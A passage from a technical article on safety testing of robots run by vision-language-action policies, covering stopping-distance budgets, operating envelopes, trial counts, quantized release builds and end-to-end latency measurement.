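| **Reaction time** | **253 ms** | **513 ms** |
| Distance while reacting | 0.253 m | 0.513 m |
| Braking distance | 0.250 m | 0.250 m |
| **Stopping distance** | **0.503 m** | **0.763 m** |
| Result with 0.60 m of clearance | Pass | Fail |

The throttled column shows the case where the chip has lost 60 percent of its throughput, the largest loss that Grover and colleagues cite. Inference then takes 90 ÷ 0.4 = 225 ms. This is longer than the 100 ms between calls, so calls run back to back and the wait for a new image also grows to 225 ms. With both delays longer, the robot starts to brake only 0.087 m before it reaches the person, and hits them at about 0.8 m/s.

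The same arithmetic limits the policy's inference time to about 143 ms, because once inference takes longer than 100 ms, the reaction time is twice the inference time plus 63 ms. A single failed call also exceeds the budget, even if the next one succeeds, because the reaction then takes 353 ms and the robot needs 0.603 m, which is 3 mm too much. A test has to count both missing and late commands, since they have nearly the same effect.

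The calculation assumes that the policy recognizes the person in the first image and responds correctly. Hardware tests can't establish that. It also assumes that the person stands still. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard known as ISO 13855, covers how far away a safeguard must detect an approaching person. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its formula for a moving machine when the person's direction of approach is unknown:

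S = K × T + D_DS + S_M + Z

Here K is the person's speed, T is the time from detection to standstill, and S_M is the distance the machine travels. D_DS allows for how far a body part can reach before the device responds, and Z covers other factors such as measurement error. For the illustrative robot, T is 0.253 s of reaction plus 0.5 s of braking, and S_M is again 0.503 m. At the standard's walking speed of 1.6 m/s, K × T adds another 1.2 m, so the robot would need to detect a person walking toward it at least 1.7 m away, before adding D_DS and Z. A clearance of 0.60 m therefore supports a claim only about people who stand still. Either the safety case has to state this as an assumption, or the robot has to detect people from farther away. The standard's formula also doesn't cover people who run, jump or fall.

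### What the robot relies on the policy for

These limits apply to the policy because the illustrative robot relies on it to stop for people. Most makers can fit a conventional safety function instead. The robots in MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection* have safety laser scanners that monitor an area called a protective field, which grows as the robot drives faster. The robot stops when someone enters the field and stays stopped until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. With such a scanner, the stopping distance depends on the response time of the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes, not on the policy.

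The most important design choice for the tests is whether the conventional safety system prevents a harm by itself. If it does, the safety argument for that harm can rest mainly on certified parts and depend much less on the policy's timing. The maker still has to show that the policy cannot slow or disable the safety system.

If the conventional system fully covers a hazard, testing the policy's hardware for that hazard is unnecessary. A late policy output doesn't matter in that case, and the maker should spend the money on a better scanner. For example, if a wheeled base can only harm people by driving into them, testing its scanner and brakes is more useful than timing millions of policy calls. But a robot with an arm or legs can hurt people in other ways.

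The robot can drop what it is carrying. A scanner that stops the wheels does not keep the gripper closed, so if the policy opens the gripper based on an old image, a crate may fall on someone standing beside the stationary robot. ISO 13855 excludes protection against gravity falls, so positioning the scanner correctly provides no evidence about this hazard. A gripper that holds its load without power would help if the computer crashed, but not if the policy commanded it to open at the wrong time.

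The arm can also move outside the scanner's field. The Robot Report advises mounting a safety scanner no higher than 300 mm where people could crawl under its field. At that height it can detect legs, but a person leaning over a table may put a hand or head near the arm while their legs remain outside the field. *General Hardware Information*, a manual chapter on mobile robots with arms, states that the arm may reach beyond fields the maker set up for transport, and calls for fields that cover the arm's work space "whenever possible". It also notes that an arm with built-in limits on speed and power may still hit someone before those limits take effect. Larger fields will make the robot stop more often. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, an industry speaker, Wise, points out that mobile robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things.

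Robots that balance are the hardest case. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional safety system built around a Unitree G1 humanoid that moves small cubes in a partly enclosed cell. A light curtain and an emergency stop button feed a safety controller, which sends the stop command over a wireless safety link. In the Siemens reference design that the paper uses for comparison, the calculated rate of dangerous failures is about one per billion hours for the detection stage and about five per billion hours for the evaluation stage. Two switches then cut the power.

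Cutting the power would topple a walking G1, so its balancing policy has to bring it to a standing stop. The policy and the program that receives the stop command run on the same computer, which has no safety rating. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim a certified safety level for the complete system. If the computer were overloaded, it could be late in both receiving the command and carrying it out, and nothing in the external system would prevent this.

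Even a prompt stop command may come when a humanoid cannot stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define a state as stoppable if a fixed fallback controller can bring the robot from there to a stable stance with at least a chosen probability. The robot must not fall, collide or exceed its joint limits on the way. They label states by running the stop in simulation, then train a network to predict which states are stoppable and to trigger a stop before the robot leaves them. Ding and colleagues note that this gives a probability and not a guarantee that a certifier could accept. Because stoppability depends on the robot's state, stopping a humanoid that is already standing still shows little, and testers need to order stops at every phase of a step. They should also test with the computer under load, since the robot may move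 from a stoppable state into one that is not during a delay of 100 ms.

The maker therefore has to decide separately for each hazard what prevents the harm. A robot could use a scanner to avoid driving into people and still depend on the policy's timing for its gripper. The illustrative robot has no scanner, so it relies on the policy alone to meet its 350 ms budget. This design is not advisable for a real product, but it makes the demands on the computer easy to see. Similar arithmetic applies to any arm movement that a scanner does not cover.

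### The operating envelope

The values in the normal column of the stopping table hold only under certain conditions. The operating envelope is the range of temperature, load, battery charge, speed and tasks for which the maker claims the robot is safe. Engineers working on self-driving vehicles use the related term "operational design domain".

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives such a domain from hazards, using automated parking as its example. It starts with a hazard such as a collision with a pedestrian, traces its causes back to conditions such as fog or poor light, and gives each condition a unit and limits. A test needs a condition as specific as "visibility below 60 m" because "fog" is too vague. For the illustrative robot, the stopping calculation shows which conditions to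 trace.

| Condition | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Air temperature and time since start | Inference time, if the chip throttles |
| Battery charge | Inference time and braking, if the available power falls |
| Load | Braking rate, and the harm if the load falls |
| Speed | Distance while reacting, and braking distance, which grows with the square of speed |
| Task and scene | Inference time, if the robot runs more software or processes more data |
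| Number of robots nearby | Messaging time, if they share a network |

The maker can often relax one limit by tightening another. At 0.8 m/s, the throttled robot travels 0.41 m while reacting and 0.16 m while braking, for a total of 0.57 m, which passes. The maker could therefore exclude the temperatures that cause throttling, or allow them with a lower speed limit. The lower limit works only if the robot reliably detects throttling and slows down before it meets anyone, so the maker also has to test this detection.

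Tests also help to set the limits, but they have to measure whether the policy meets its safety constraints. Senczyszyn and colleagues flew a learned drone policy past a tree in simulation. It succeeded in every run without wind and in a wind of 2.25 m/s, in 95 percent of runs at 4.5 m/s and in 55 percent at 9 m/s. They concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles resembled those in training. Yet even without wind, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m their safety constraint allowed. They still counted those runs as successes because the drone reached the other side without hitting anything.

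Their method also calls for simulating sensor delays of up to five frames and actuator delays of up to five time steps. This can give a team an early estimate of how much delay a policy tolerates, but the team still has to find out how much delay the target hardware produces.

Software can refine an envelope, but an engineer has to check the result. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used decision trees to learn tighter limits from simulated drives. One rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h under overlapping conditions. In heavy rain at high speed, the rules allow driving only when visibility is 2,615 m or less. Visibility is the study's measure of fog, so the vehicle could drive in thick fog but not in clear air. This probably reflects gaps in the simulated data, and a maker who copied the rule into a safety case would be claiming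 safety in the wrong conditions.

### How much testing a claim needs

One successful stop shows that the robot can meet its limit, but not how often it will miss it. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

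(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent.

To claim that at most 1 percent of stops fail, the team needs 299 trials without a failure. This claim may still be weak, because if a robot has to stop for someone ten times a day, a 1 percent failure rate means one failed stop every ten days on average.

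Counting individual calls instead of hours gives the same hourly bound. The illustrative robot makes 36,000 calls an hour, so three hours without a late or missing command give 108,000 clean calls. The bound is then 3/108,000 per call, or one miss an hour. The call rate cancels out, so three clean hours support a claim of at most one miss an hour whether the policy runs at 10 Hz or 50 Hz. By the same rule, supporting the failure rate of performance level *d* by testing alone would take three million clean hours.

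Small samples give much weaker support than they may seem to. Twenty clean drone flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 percent. If the 95 percent success rate at 4.5 m/s means 19 flights out of 20, the failure rate at that speed could be as high as about 22 percent. Pilz explains that a maker who measures T for ISO 13855 uses the highest of ten measurements. Similarly, up to 26 percent of later stops could take longer than the highest measurement. Using ten measurements may be acceptable for relays and brakes whose timing hardly varies, but inference times can have a long tail.

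The team also has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every failure. With one failure, it needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the 1 percent claim. It cannot repeat the test until it gets a batch with no failures. A robot that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 299 trials, but about a 23 percent chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. If the team fixes a fault in the software, the count starts again because the fix creates a new build.

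The greatest weakness of the 3/n rule on a robot computer is that it assumes calls are independent. They are not, because each call warms the chip for the next. Suppose the illustrative robot throttles after 45 minutes of continuous work. A team that runs six half-hour tests, and lets the robot cool in between, will collect 108,000 calls without a miss and calculate an upper bound of one miss an hour. In the first full shift, every call after the 45th minute will be late. The bound will be too low by a factor of tens of thousands, because no test ran long enough for the robot to throttle.

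Memory growth has the same effect over a longer time. If a program has 4,000 MB of free memory and loses 20 MB a minute, it runs out after 200 minutes. A three-hour test ends 20 minutes too early to detect this, even if it is repeated a hundred times. Testing more robots doesn't help either, because the leak is a systematic failure. In Negri's example of the crowded fleet, a test with 20 robots would also miss the problem, which is that all 50 robots slow down together.

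Misses may also cluster when they do the most harm. In Negri's scene with 15 people and 8 robots, latency rises because the scene is crowded, so the computer is slowest when the robot is most likely to need a quick stop. If one call in 36,000 failed at random instead, the failure would rarely coincide with a person stepping into view. An average over a whole shift does not show when the misses occur.

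A team can deal with dependence by counting larger units. If heat and memory start afresh with each shift, a complete shift is one trial, however many calls it contains. One clean shift supports only the claim that at most 95 percent of shifts contain a failure, and it takes 59 clean shifts to bring this down to 5 percent. Running that many shifts is slow, so it makes sense to look for the causes of failure directly. The team can heat the robot until its temperature and clock speed settle, run it long enough to reveal any growth in memory use, and give it the busiest scene in the operating envelope. It can then apply the 3/n rule to repeated trials in that state to estimate the remaining random variation.

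## Fixing the release build and checking that it behaves like the trained model

Failure-free trials are evidence only about the program that ran in them. Training produces weights in a Python framework such as PyTorch, and engineers then convert the network several times so that it fits the target hardware and runs fast. Each conversion can change the commands the network outputs. Before measuring anything on the robot, engineers should fix one release build, which is the exact weights, number format, inference software, drivers, clock settings and power mode that will ship. They then have to check how closely this build reproduces the trained model.

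### From the trained network to the shipped program

The first conversion is export, in which a tool rewrites the network in a format that other software can read. A common format is ONNX, which lists the network's operations and weights. Valot and colleagues point out that ONNX does not specify some details, such as the result when a value is too large for its number format. Those details depend on the software on the robot.

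An inference engine then compiles the exported network for one chip. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* explains that the company's engine, TensorRT, picks the fastest available GPU routine for each layer. The choice affects the output because routines add numbers in different orders. A computer rounds after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Even two builds from the same file can differ. According to a reply in orong13's forum thread *Two TRT compiled engines that were generated from the same Onnx model*, this happens because TensorRT chooses routines by timing them, and the timings vary.

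Quantization makes larger changes. A weight stored in 4 bits can take only 16 values within its group, so quantization replaces the original weight with one of them. Some engines also quantize activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *VLAQuantBench* that quantizing a tiny part of a network can sharply reduce its success rate. Before quantization, OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with about 7 billion parameters, succeeded in all 200 episodes of one simulated test. Success fell to 18 percent when they quantized only its last layer, which has 28,672 weights, but was 97.5 percent when they quantized the other layers instead.

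Reducing the precision of two groups of layers together can lower the success rate by far more than the sum of their separate losses. In π0.5, a successor to π0, reducing one group to 4 bits lowered the success rate by 1 point and reducing another lowered it by 5.5 points, but reducing both lowered it by 97.5 points. Calibration, which uses sample inputs to set the rounding, removed this failure in π0.5, but the same recipe made π0 worse. A team therefore has to test the complete build, because tests of its parts do not predict the result.

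Changes in input processing are easy to miss because the wrong values often look plausible. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) reproduced published results for six VLAs and traced several large discrepancies to undocumented settings. Omitting the image-cropping step lowered one model's score by about 3 points. X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.8 to 42 percent when it received the robot's position from the wrong source. Using a different rotation convention cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on long tasks from 95 to 56 percent. The researchers found these errors only by comparing intermediate values with those in the original code.

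### What the release build contains

The team has to freeze and identify everything that can change a command or its timing.

| Part of the build | What to record |
|---|---|
| Network | Weights, vocabulary for instructions, and the training run they came from |
| Number format | Bits for weights and activations in each layer, and the calibration data |
| Inference engine | The compiled file itself, with the engine's version and build settings |
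| System software | Operating system, GPU driver, firmware and libraries |
| Input processing | Camera settings, cropping, resizing, units and coordinate conventions |
| Action generation | Number of refinement steps, source of random noise and execution horizon |
| Output processing | Scaling, limits, and whether commands are absolute positions or changes in position |
| Hardware settings | Computer model, clock settings, power mode and fan control |

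Settings outside the network can matter as much as the weights. *vla.cpp* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolVLA, a small VLA, on a Jetson with 8 GB of memory and changed only the execution horizon, which is the number of actions the policy carries out between observations. The policy succeeded in 49 of 50 simulated episodes with a horizon of 16, and in 19 of 50 with a horizon of 50.

The compiled engine belongs in the archive because rebuilding it from the same weights may produce a different program. TensorRT records its version in each engine file and compares it with the version that loads the file, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*. NVIDIA also warns that calibration tables may not work across TensorRT versions. An engine file can run code on the robot, so NVIDIA advises signing it and checking its integrity, as with any other executable. The robot can confirm at startup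 that it has the files the team tested by checking each file's checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents.

A release build can run incorrectly even when its files are correct. In early runs, Xu, Jin and colleagues believed they had quantized the activations of OpenVLA-OFT's action generator, but the software had skipped that step without reporting an error. The model therefore looked much more tolerant of quantization than it was. A team testing a release build should log the number formats each layer uses at run time, as well as those set in the configuration file.

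### Comparing outputs on recorded inputs

The easiest check is to give the trained model and the release build the same inputs. The team records camera images, instructions and joint angles from every task and from the edges of the operating envelope. It runs the model on its original computer and the build on the target, then compares the action chunks. If a policy starts from random numbers, both runs must use the same ones, or the outputs will differ even if the programs match.

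Nguyen and colleagues use two measures, where A is the release build's output and B is the trained model's:

largest error = max |A_i − B_i|

relative error = ‖A − B‖ ÷ ‖B‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. If the outputs differ too much, the team compares intermediate values to find the first step where the two programs diverge.

This method uncovered a fault in SmolVLA. The policy divides each image into patches and looks up a learned value for each patch's position. A small rounding difference moved some patches across a boundary, so the program looked up the wrong value. The largest error was 1.97, enough to reverse the command to the gripper. When the developers matched the original rounding, success in one simulated task rose from 2 of 10 episodes to 9 of 10. The method does not always find the cause of a difference. Another model, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in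 88 of 100 episodes in their software and 99 in PyTorch, and they could not explain the gap.

Averages can hide the most dangerous errors. An hour of recordings from the illustrative robot contains 36,000 calls. Suppose a person is in view in 20 of them, and the trained model stops in all 20 but the release build drives on. If the two programs match on every other call, they agree on 99.94 percent of calls. The team should set a separate error limit for inputs that require a stop, and examine the largest errors individually.

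### How aviation preserves a model's meaning

Under the draft aviation process ED-324, the version on the aircraft has to keep the properties that engineers verified in the trained model. Valot and colleagues call this semantics preservation, and their method for checking it gives the implementation an error budget. For average error, the rule is

average error on target ≤ average error of trained model + largest difference between their outputs

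One example is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. On its normalized scale, the trained model's average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, so no output of the release build could differ from the trained model's by more than 0.017. Another accuracy measure reduced this allowance to 0.008. A version using 32-bit numbers on an embedded processor differed by less than 0.000001. In trials on a server, the 16-bit format FP16 also passed, but BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits, differed by about 0.02 and failed. The description of a release build therefore needs to name the number format as well as the number of bits.

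Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, set a stricter rule for a newer version of the network, requiring its output on the aircraft's computer to match the trained model's bit for bit. The network estimates the weight at takeoff from 14 flight readings, sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. Its average error also had to be below 3 percent of the maximum takeoff weight, and it had to run in under 1 ms.

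The release build matched the trained model on every test input in eight of the nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format tested. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single operations that round once instead of twice. For example, with three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. The merged operation rounds only after the subtraction, which leaves 0.0088. A stricter compiler setting restored the match.

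The trained model's average error was 1.9 percent of the maximum takeoff weight. The exact match allowed the engineers to claim the same accuracy on the target, but they still had to measure the computing time there. Because a test set can't cover every input, they calculated the largest values each layer could produce from any permitted input and confirmed that the number format could hold them. To make these limits possible, they had replaced some of the network's internal functions with simpler ones that keep values between 0 and 1. This can reduce accuracy, so the model may need more training.

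Only part of this method works for a VLA. A 4-bit version cannot match its 16-bit original exactly, and because many movements can complete the same task, the team has no single correct command to derive an error budget from. The team can still compare outputs to find programming errors, but it also has to test how well the release build performs tasks.

### Checking for numerical overflow

FP16 cannot hold a value above 65,504. A larger result overflows and usually becomes infinity, which can spread through later calculations or crash the program. The helicopter engineers could calculate safe limits for a small network. In a network with billions of parameters, such limits tend to be too wide to be useful, so testers usually have to log the largest value in each layer and look for values close to the format's maximum.

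*LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared quantized versions of four VLAs. In a version of π0.5 that used AWQ, a common quantization method, one image produced an activation above the FP16 maximum. The overflow crashed the server that ran the policy, and the remaining 68 of the 500 episodes in that set of tasks counted as failures. Success was 97.7 percent in the episodes that ran and 84.4 percent overall. Testing this version on recorded inputs had not revealed the problem, as its relative error was only 3.6 percent.

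Two other versions used AWQ with different GPU routines. Each completed 2,000 episodes, but both failed when Bukhari and colleagues replayed the image that had caused the crash. Those episodes had not exposed the fault because none of them included that image. On a robot, the same crash would stop new commands from reaching the servos. A team that finds such an image should add it to its recorded inputs and replay it on every later build.

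### Rerunning tasks in closed loop

In a closed-loop test, each command moves the robot, which changes the next image. A small error can grow over hundreds of steps, or the policy may correct it. The team can connect the target computer to a simulator on another machine, so that the simulator does not use the target's memory. The team also has to use the same simulator version throughout, since Xu, Jin and colleagues found that one update changed how objects settled at the start of an episode.

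*LoopQ* is the largest closed-loop comparison of this kind, with more than 180,000 simulated episodes across π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and UniVLA. Within each comparison, Bukhari and colleagues changed only the quantization method and the GPU routines that ran it, keeping the weights, the engine and the choice of layers to quantize the same. They tested plain rounding, two general methods that use sample data (AWQ and GPTQ) and two methods designed for VLAs (ActQuant and QuantVLA). GR00T and UniVLA ran with rounded weights but ordinary arithmetic, so the results for these two models show task success but not the speed of a quantized model.

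On LIBERO, most versions closely matched their originals. The 16-bit π0.5 succeeded in 96.5 percent of episodes, and its 4-bit and 8-bit versions made with general methods succeeded in 96.7 to 97.6 percent, apart from the one that crashed. All the GR00T versions were within 0.3 percentage points of the original. Errors on recorded inputs did not predict these success rates; among the π0.5 versions made with general methods, the error varied about twentyfold with no measurable effect.

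*LoopQ* and *VLAQuantBench* quantized different layers, so these results do not necessarily contradict the collapse of OpenVLA-OFT in *VLAQuantBench*. *LoopQ* kept the action generator at 16 bits in its low-bit versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, including the small output layer that caused the collapse. A statement such as "4-bit weights are safe" is therefore of little use unless it lists which layers were quantized.

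### How many episodes a comparison needs

Small samples can make a worse build look equal or even better. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that 200 episodes can reliably detect only differences above 9.4 points, whereas their 2,000 LIBERO episodes can detect a difference of 1.6 points. In its original tests, which used 200 episodes, QuantVLA scored 1.5 points higher than the unquantized GR00T. *LoopQ* tested it with 2,000 episodes and found that it scored 0.2 points lower.

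A standard approximation shows where such numbers come from. If two builds each run n separate episodes and succeed at a rate of about p, the smallest difference that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting is

difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

At 96.5 percent success, the limit is 1.6 points for 2,000 episodes and about 5 points for 200. The 9.4-point limit for 200 episodes applies at a success rate near 87 percent, because results vary more when failures are more common. Random noise inside the policy adds to the variation. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that GR00T N1.5's success rates varied by 2 to 3 percent across repeated tests on identical scenes.

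A comparison is more sensitive when both builds attempt the same tasks and the team counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose that, out of 2,016 tasks, only the trained model succeeds in 150 and only the release build succeeds in 104. The release build then succeeds in 46 fewer tasks, a loss of 2.3 percentage points. If the builds were equally good, each of the 254 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either build, and a gap of 46 or more in either direction would occur less than 1 percent of the time. *LoopQ* uses this method, called McNemar's test.

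A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two builds are equal. If the split were 110 to 100, the measured loss would be only 0.5 points, but its 95 percent upper confidence bound would be about 1.7 points. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it can accept, then check whether the upper bound is below that limit.

### Changing the lighting, camera and wording

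Standard tasks can hide losses because they are easy for the policy. Bukhari and colleagues repeated their comparisons on LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera position, lighting, background, wording, object layout, sensor noise and the robot's starting position. Each version attempted the same tasks as its original. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

| Model and quantization | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus |
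|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding to 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5, ActQuant at 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant at 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ActQuant at 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ at 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

The average also doesn't show where the losses occur. QuantVLA lost 10.8 points when the camera moved and 6.6 when the wording changed. At the hardest level, it succeeded 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for the original, probably because rounding error changes decisions in which the policy already had low confidence. However, plain rounding to 4 bits caused no measurable loss for π0.5.

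Changing only the engine had a similar effect. The same 16-bit π0.5 file scored 86.6 percent on LIBERO-plus in *LoopQ*'s engine and 82.9 percent in ActQuant's, although the scores were nearly equal on LIBERO. ActQuant's engine reuses one set of random numbers for every call, so an uncertain policy may repeat an action that has just failed. This accounts for about half the gap, and differences in image and text processing may explain the rest. Bukhari and colleagues describe both explanations as exploratory.

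The trained model may also be fragile. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded from about 98 percent of the standard starting positions in one set of tasks. From other positions, X-VLA succeeded 22.1 percent of the time and π0.5 89.5 percent. A release build that perfectly reproduced X-VLA would have the same weakness, so the team has to set both a minimum standard for the build and a maximum drop from the trained model's performance.

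For the example robot, useful changes to test include a dim aisle, sunlight on the lens, a knocked camera mount and a reworded instruction. In each condition, the team should record whether the robot commands a stop for a person, because a build can complete more tasks while stopping less reliably.

### What carries over from one chip to another

Bukhari and colleagues also ran the same files on three NVIDIA chips: the H100 for data centers, the smaller L4, and the Jetson AGX Thor for robots. They tested 15 versions, each on 120 LIBERO episodes and 252 LIBERO-plus tasks. The outcome, success or failure, was the same across the chips in 90 to 99 percent of cases.

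The agreement on LIBERO is less informative than it seems, because two builds that each succeed 95 percent of the time would agree on about 90 percent of episodes by chance. It is more informative on LIBERO-plus, where success rates ranged from about 50 to 90 percent. The test had so few tasks that it could confirm only losses of about 5 percentage points or more. The results support using task success from another chip as partial evidence, followed by a smaller test on the target.

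Speed did not carry over. The table gives milliseconds per call. The 4-bit versions use plain rounding. One GPU routine calculates with 8-bit integers, and the other expands the weights to 16 bits before calculating.

| Version | H100 | L4 | Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 16-bit | 67 | 167 | 186 |
| π0.5, 4-bit, integer routine | 89 | 154 | 247 |
| π0.5, 4-bit, expanding routine | 83 | 189 | 213 |
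| OpenVLA-OFT, 16-bit | 77 | 286 | 255 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4-bit, integer routine | not measured | 247 | 446 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4-bit, expanding routine | 103 | 352 | 341 |

The integer routine made both models faster on the L4 and much slower on the Thor. Quantization often saved no time because the chip had to convert the numbers during each call. It also didn't change π0.5's action generator, which took 63 percent of GPU time on the H100. The engine mattered more than the number format. A compiled PyTorch version of the 16-bit π0.5 took 32 ms on the H100 and 126 ms on the Thor.

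If quantization slowed the illustrative robot's policy by a third, inference would take 120 ms instead of 90 ms and the reaction time would be 303 ms, within the 350 ms budget. If it slowed the policy by 75 percent, as it did OpenVLA-OFT on the Thor with the integer routine, the reaction time would be 378 ms, and the robot would need 0.63 m to stop but have only 0.60 m.

Memory savings were more consistent. On the H100, 4-bit versions reduced π0.5's peak memory use from 7.0 GiB to between 3.0 and 3.5 GiB, and the savings on the Thor were similar. But ActQuant's engine used 6.7 GiB for the 16-bit model on the H100 and 13.6 GiB on the Thor. The Thor measurement also includes copies held for the CPU. The team therefore has to measure memory on the target as well.

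None of these episodes tested whether commands arrived in time. One 4-bit version of π0.5 took 453 ms per call on the H100, nearly seven times as long as the original model, and still succeeded in 97.2 percent of LIBERO episodes. The Thor also ran with its fan at maximum and its clocks locked, and it never got hot enough to throttle.

### Confirming the result on a real robot

All of *LoopQ*'s episodes were simulated, and results on physical robots can differ. In the LIBERO simulator, Xu, Jin and colleagues found that π0.5 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations performed about as well as the original. They then trained separate versions for a Franka robot arm and ran 50 trials of each version on each of two tasks. In the same format, π0.5 succeeded in 22 percent of trials on one task and 32 percent on the other. Versions with 8-bit weights and activations stayed within 6 percentage points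 of their originals. The study does not identify the cause, because the weights and tasks differed from those in simulation, but the result is a good reason to repeat the comparison on the robot that will ship.

Physical trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene each time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60 per setting. With an ordinary test, the team has to fix the number of trials in advance. The paper's method, STEP, lets the team check the results after every pair of trials and stop early if the difference is clear. The team sets only the error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. If the builds' results remain too close to tell apart, the test is inconclusive.

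Recording more than success or failure can also make each trial more informative. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to richer measures of performance. For the illustrative robot, testers could measure the distance between the robot and a dummy when it stops. A build that stops 2 cm away and one that stops 10 cm away both avoid a collision, but the first has almost no margin left.

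## Testing latency

A release build can reproduce the trained model's outputs exactly but deliver them too late. The illustrative robot must start to brake within 350 ms of a person coming into view. It normally takes 253 ms, of which the policy takes only 90 ms. A latency test therefore has to cover the whole path from the camera to the motors, with the computer under the same load as in operation, and find the slowest responses.

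### What to time

Published latencies usually cover only part of this path, and which part varies between papers. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* measures from when the observation is acquired until the actions are in the robot's control queue, including any network transfer. *TurboVLA* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.2 ms for a small VLA on a desktop graphics card, measured from the model's input to the finished action chunk. Other benchmarks time only the GPU, with the data already in its memory.

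A latency measurement can leave out much of the delay. When Xu and colleagues ran GR00T N1.7 on a Jetson, a call to their fastest version took 46 ms. The CPU spent about 18 ms of that (39 percent) preparing the images and the instruction, so a timer that covered only the GPU would have shown at most 28 ms. On the illustrative robot, even a timer around the complete policy call would leave out 163 ms of waiting, camera delay, messaging and motor response.

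*Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026) uses several timing boundaries. It times separate parts of SmolVLA with GPU timers, times the whole policy on a PC, and runs closed-loop tests in which a Jetson receives observations over a network. The study lists these boundaries so that readers compare only measurements with the same boundaries. However, it did not archive the Jetson's power mode or clock state, either of which can change the timing. The end point of a measurement can also vary. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) describes FASTER, a method that aims to shorten the time to the first action, which can be much less than the time to the complete chunk.

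Latency needs to be measured separately from call rate. Jiang and colleagues modeled a robot that reaches a distant data center over a 4G connection. If the robot sends new images without waiting for earlier results, it can receive about 50 results a second, but each is 273 ms old when it arrives.

A complete test of the illustrative robot records five events.

| Event | How to record it | Common mistake |
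|---|---|---|
| A dummy comes into view | A switch on the panel that hides the dummy | Starting the timer when software receives the image |
| The camera exposes an image | The camera's hardware timestamp, checked with a flashing light in view | Using the time at which the image arrived |
| The policy call starts and ends | A log entry and a signal on an output pin | Stopping the timer before the GPU has finished |
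| The command reaches the motor controller | A log entry on the controller | Using the time at which the policy sent it |
| Braking starts | Motor current or wheel speed | Assuming that the motors respond at once |

The third mistake is easy to make because a program sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. The program has to wait until the GPU reports that it has finished before stopping the timer.

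### Where the time goes

A simple calculation gives the shortest time a call can take. If a measurement comes out below it, there is an error in the test or in the assumptions. Consider a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, which generates actions token by token. For each token, the chip reads 14 GB of weights. At the Jetson Thor's 273 GB/s, this takes

14 GB ÷ 273 GB/s = 51 ms

One command for an arm with a gripper typically needs seven tokens, so it takes at least 0.36 s. The illustrative robot allows 143 ms for inference, which is enough time for only two tokens. Better software can change this only by reading fewer bytes per token, for example by using smaller weights or producing several tokens in one pass.

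Measured times can come close to this floor. VLA-0, the slowest model that Xu and colleagues tested, has 3.75 billion parameters, so reading all of them takes about 27 ms. It generated 208 tokens in a 6.3 s call, or about 30 ms per token. The true floor is slightly below 27 ms because the vision encoder runs once per call rather than for every token.

The gap between calculated and measured latency is often wider for models that refine a whole chunk of actions at once. Jiang and colleagues predict that π0 can run 19 times a second on the Thor, or 52.6 ms per call, of which the vision encoder takes 6.1 ms, the language model 20.3 ms and the action generator 26.2 ms. When they checked their method on a desktop card, hand-tuned software reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed.

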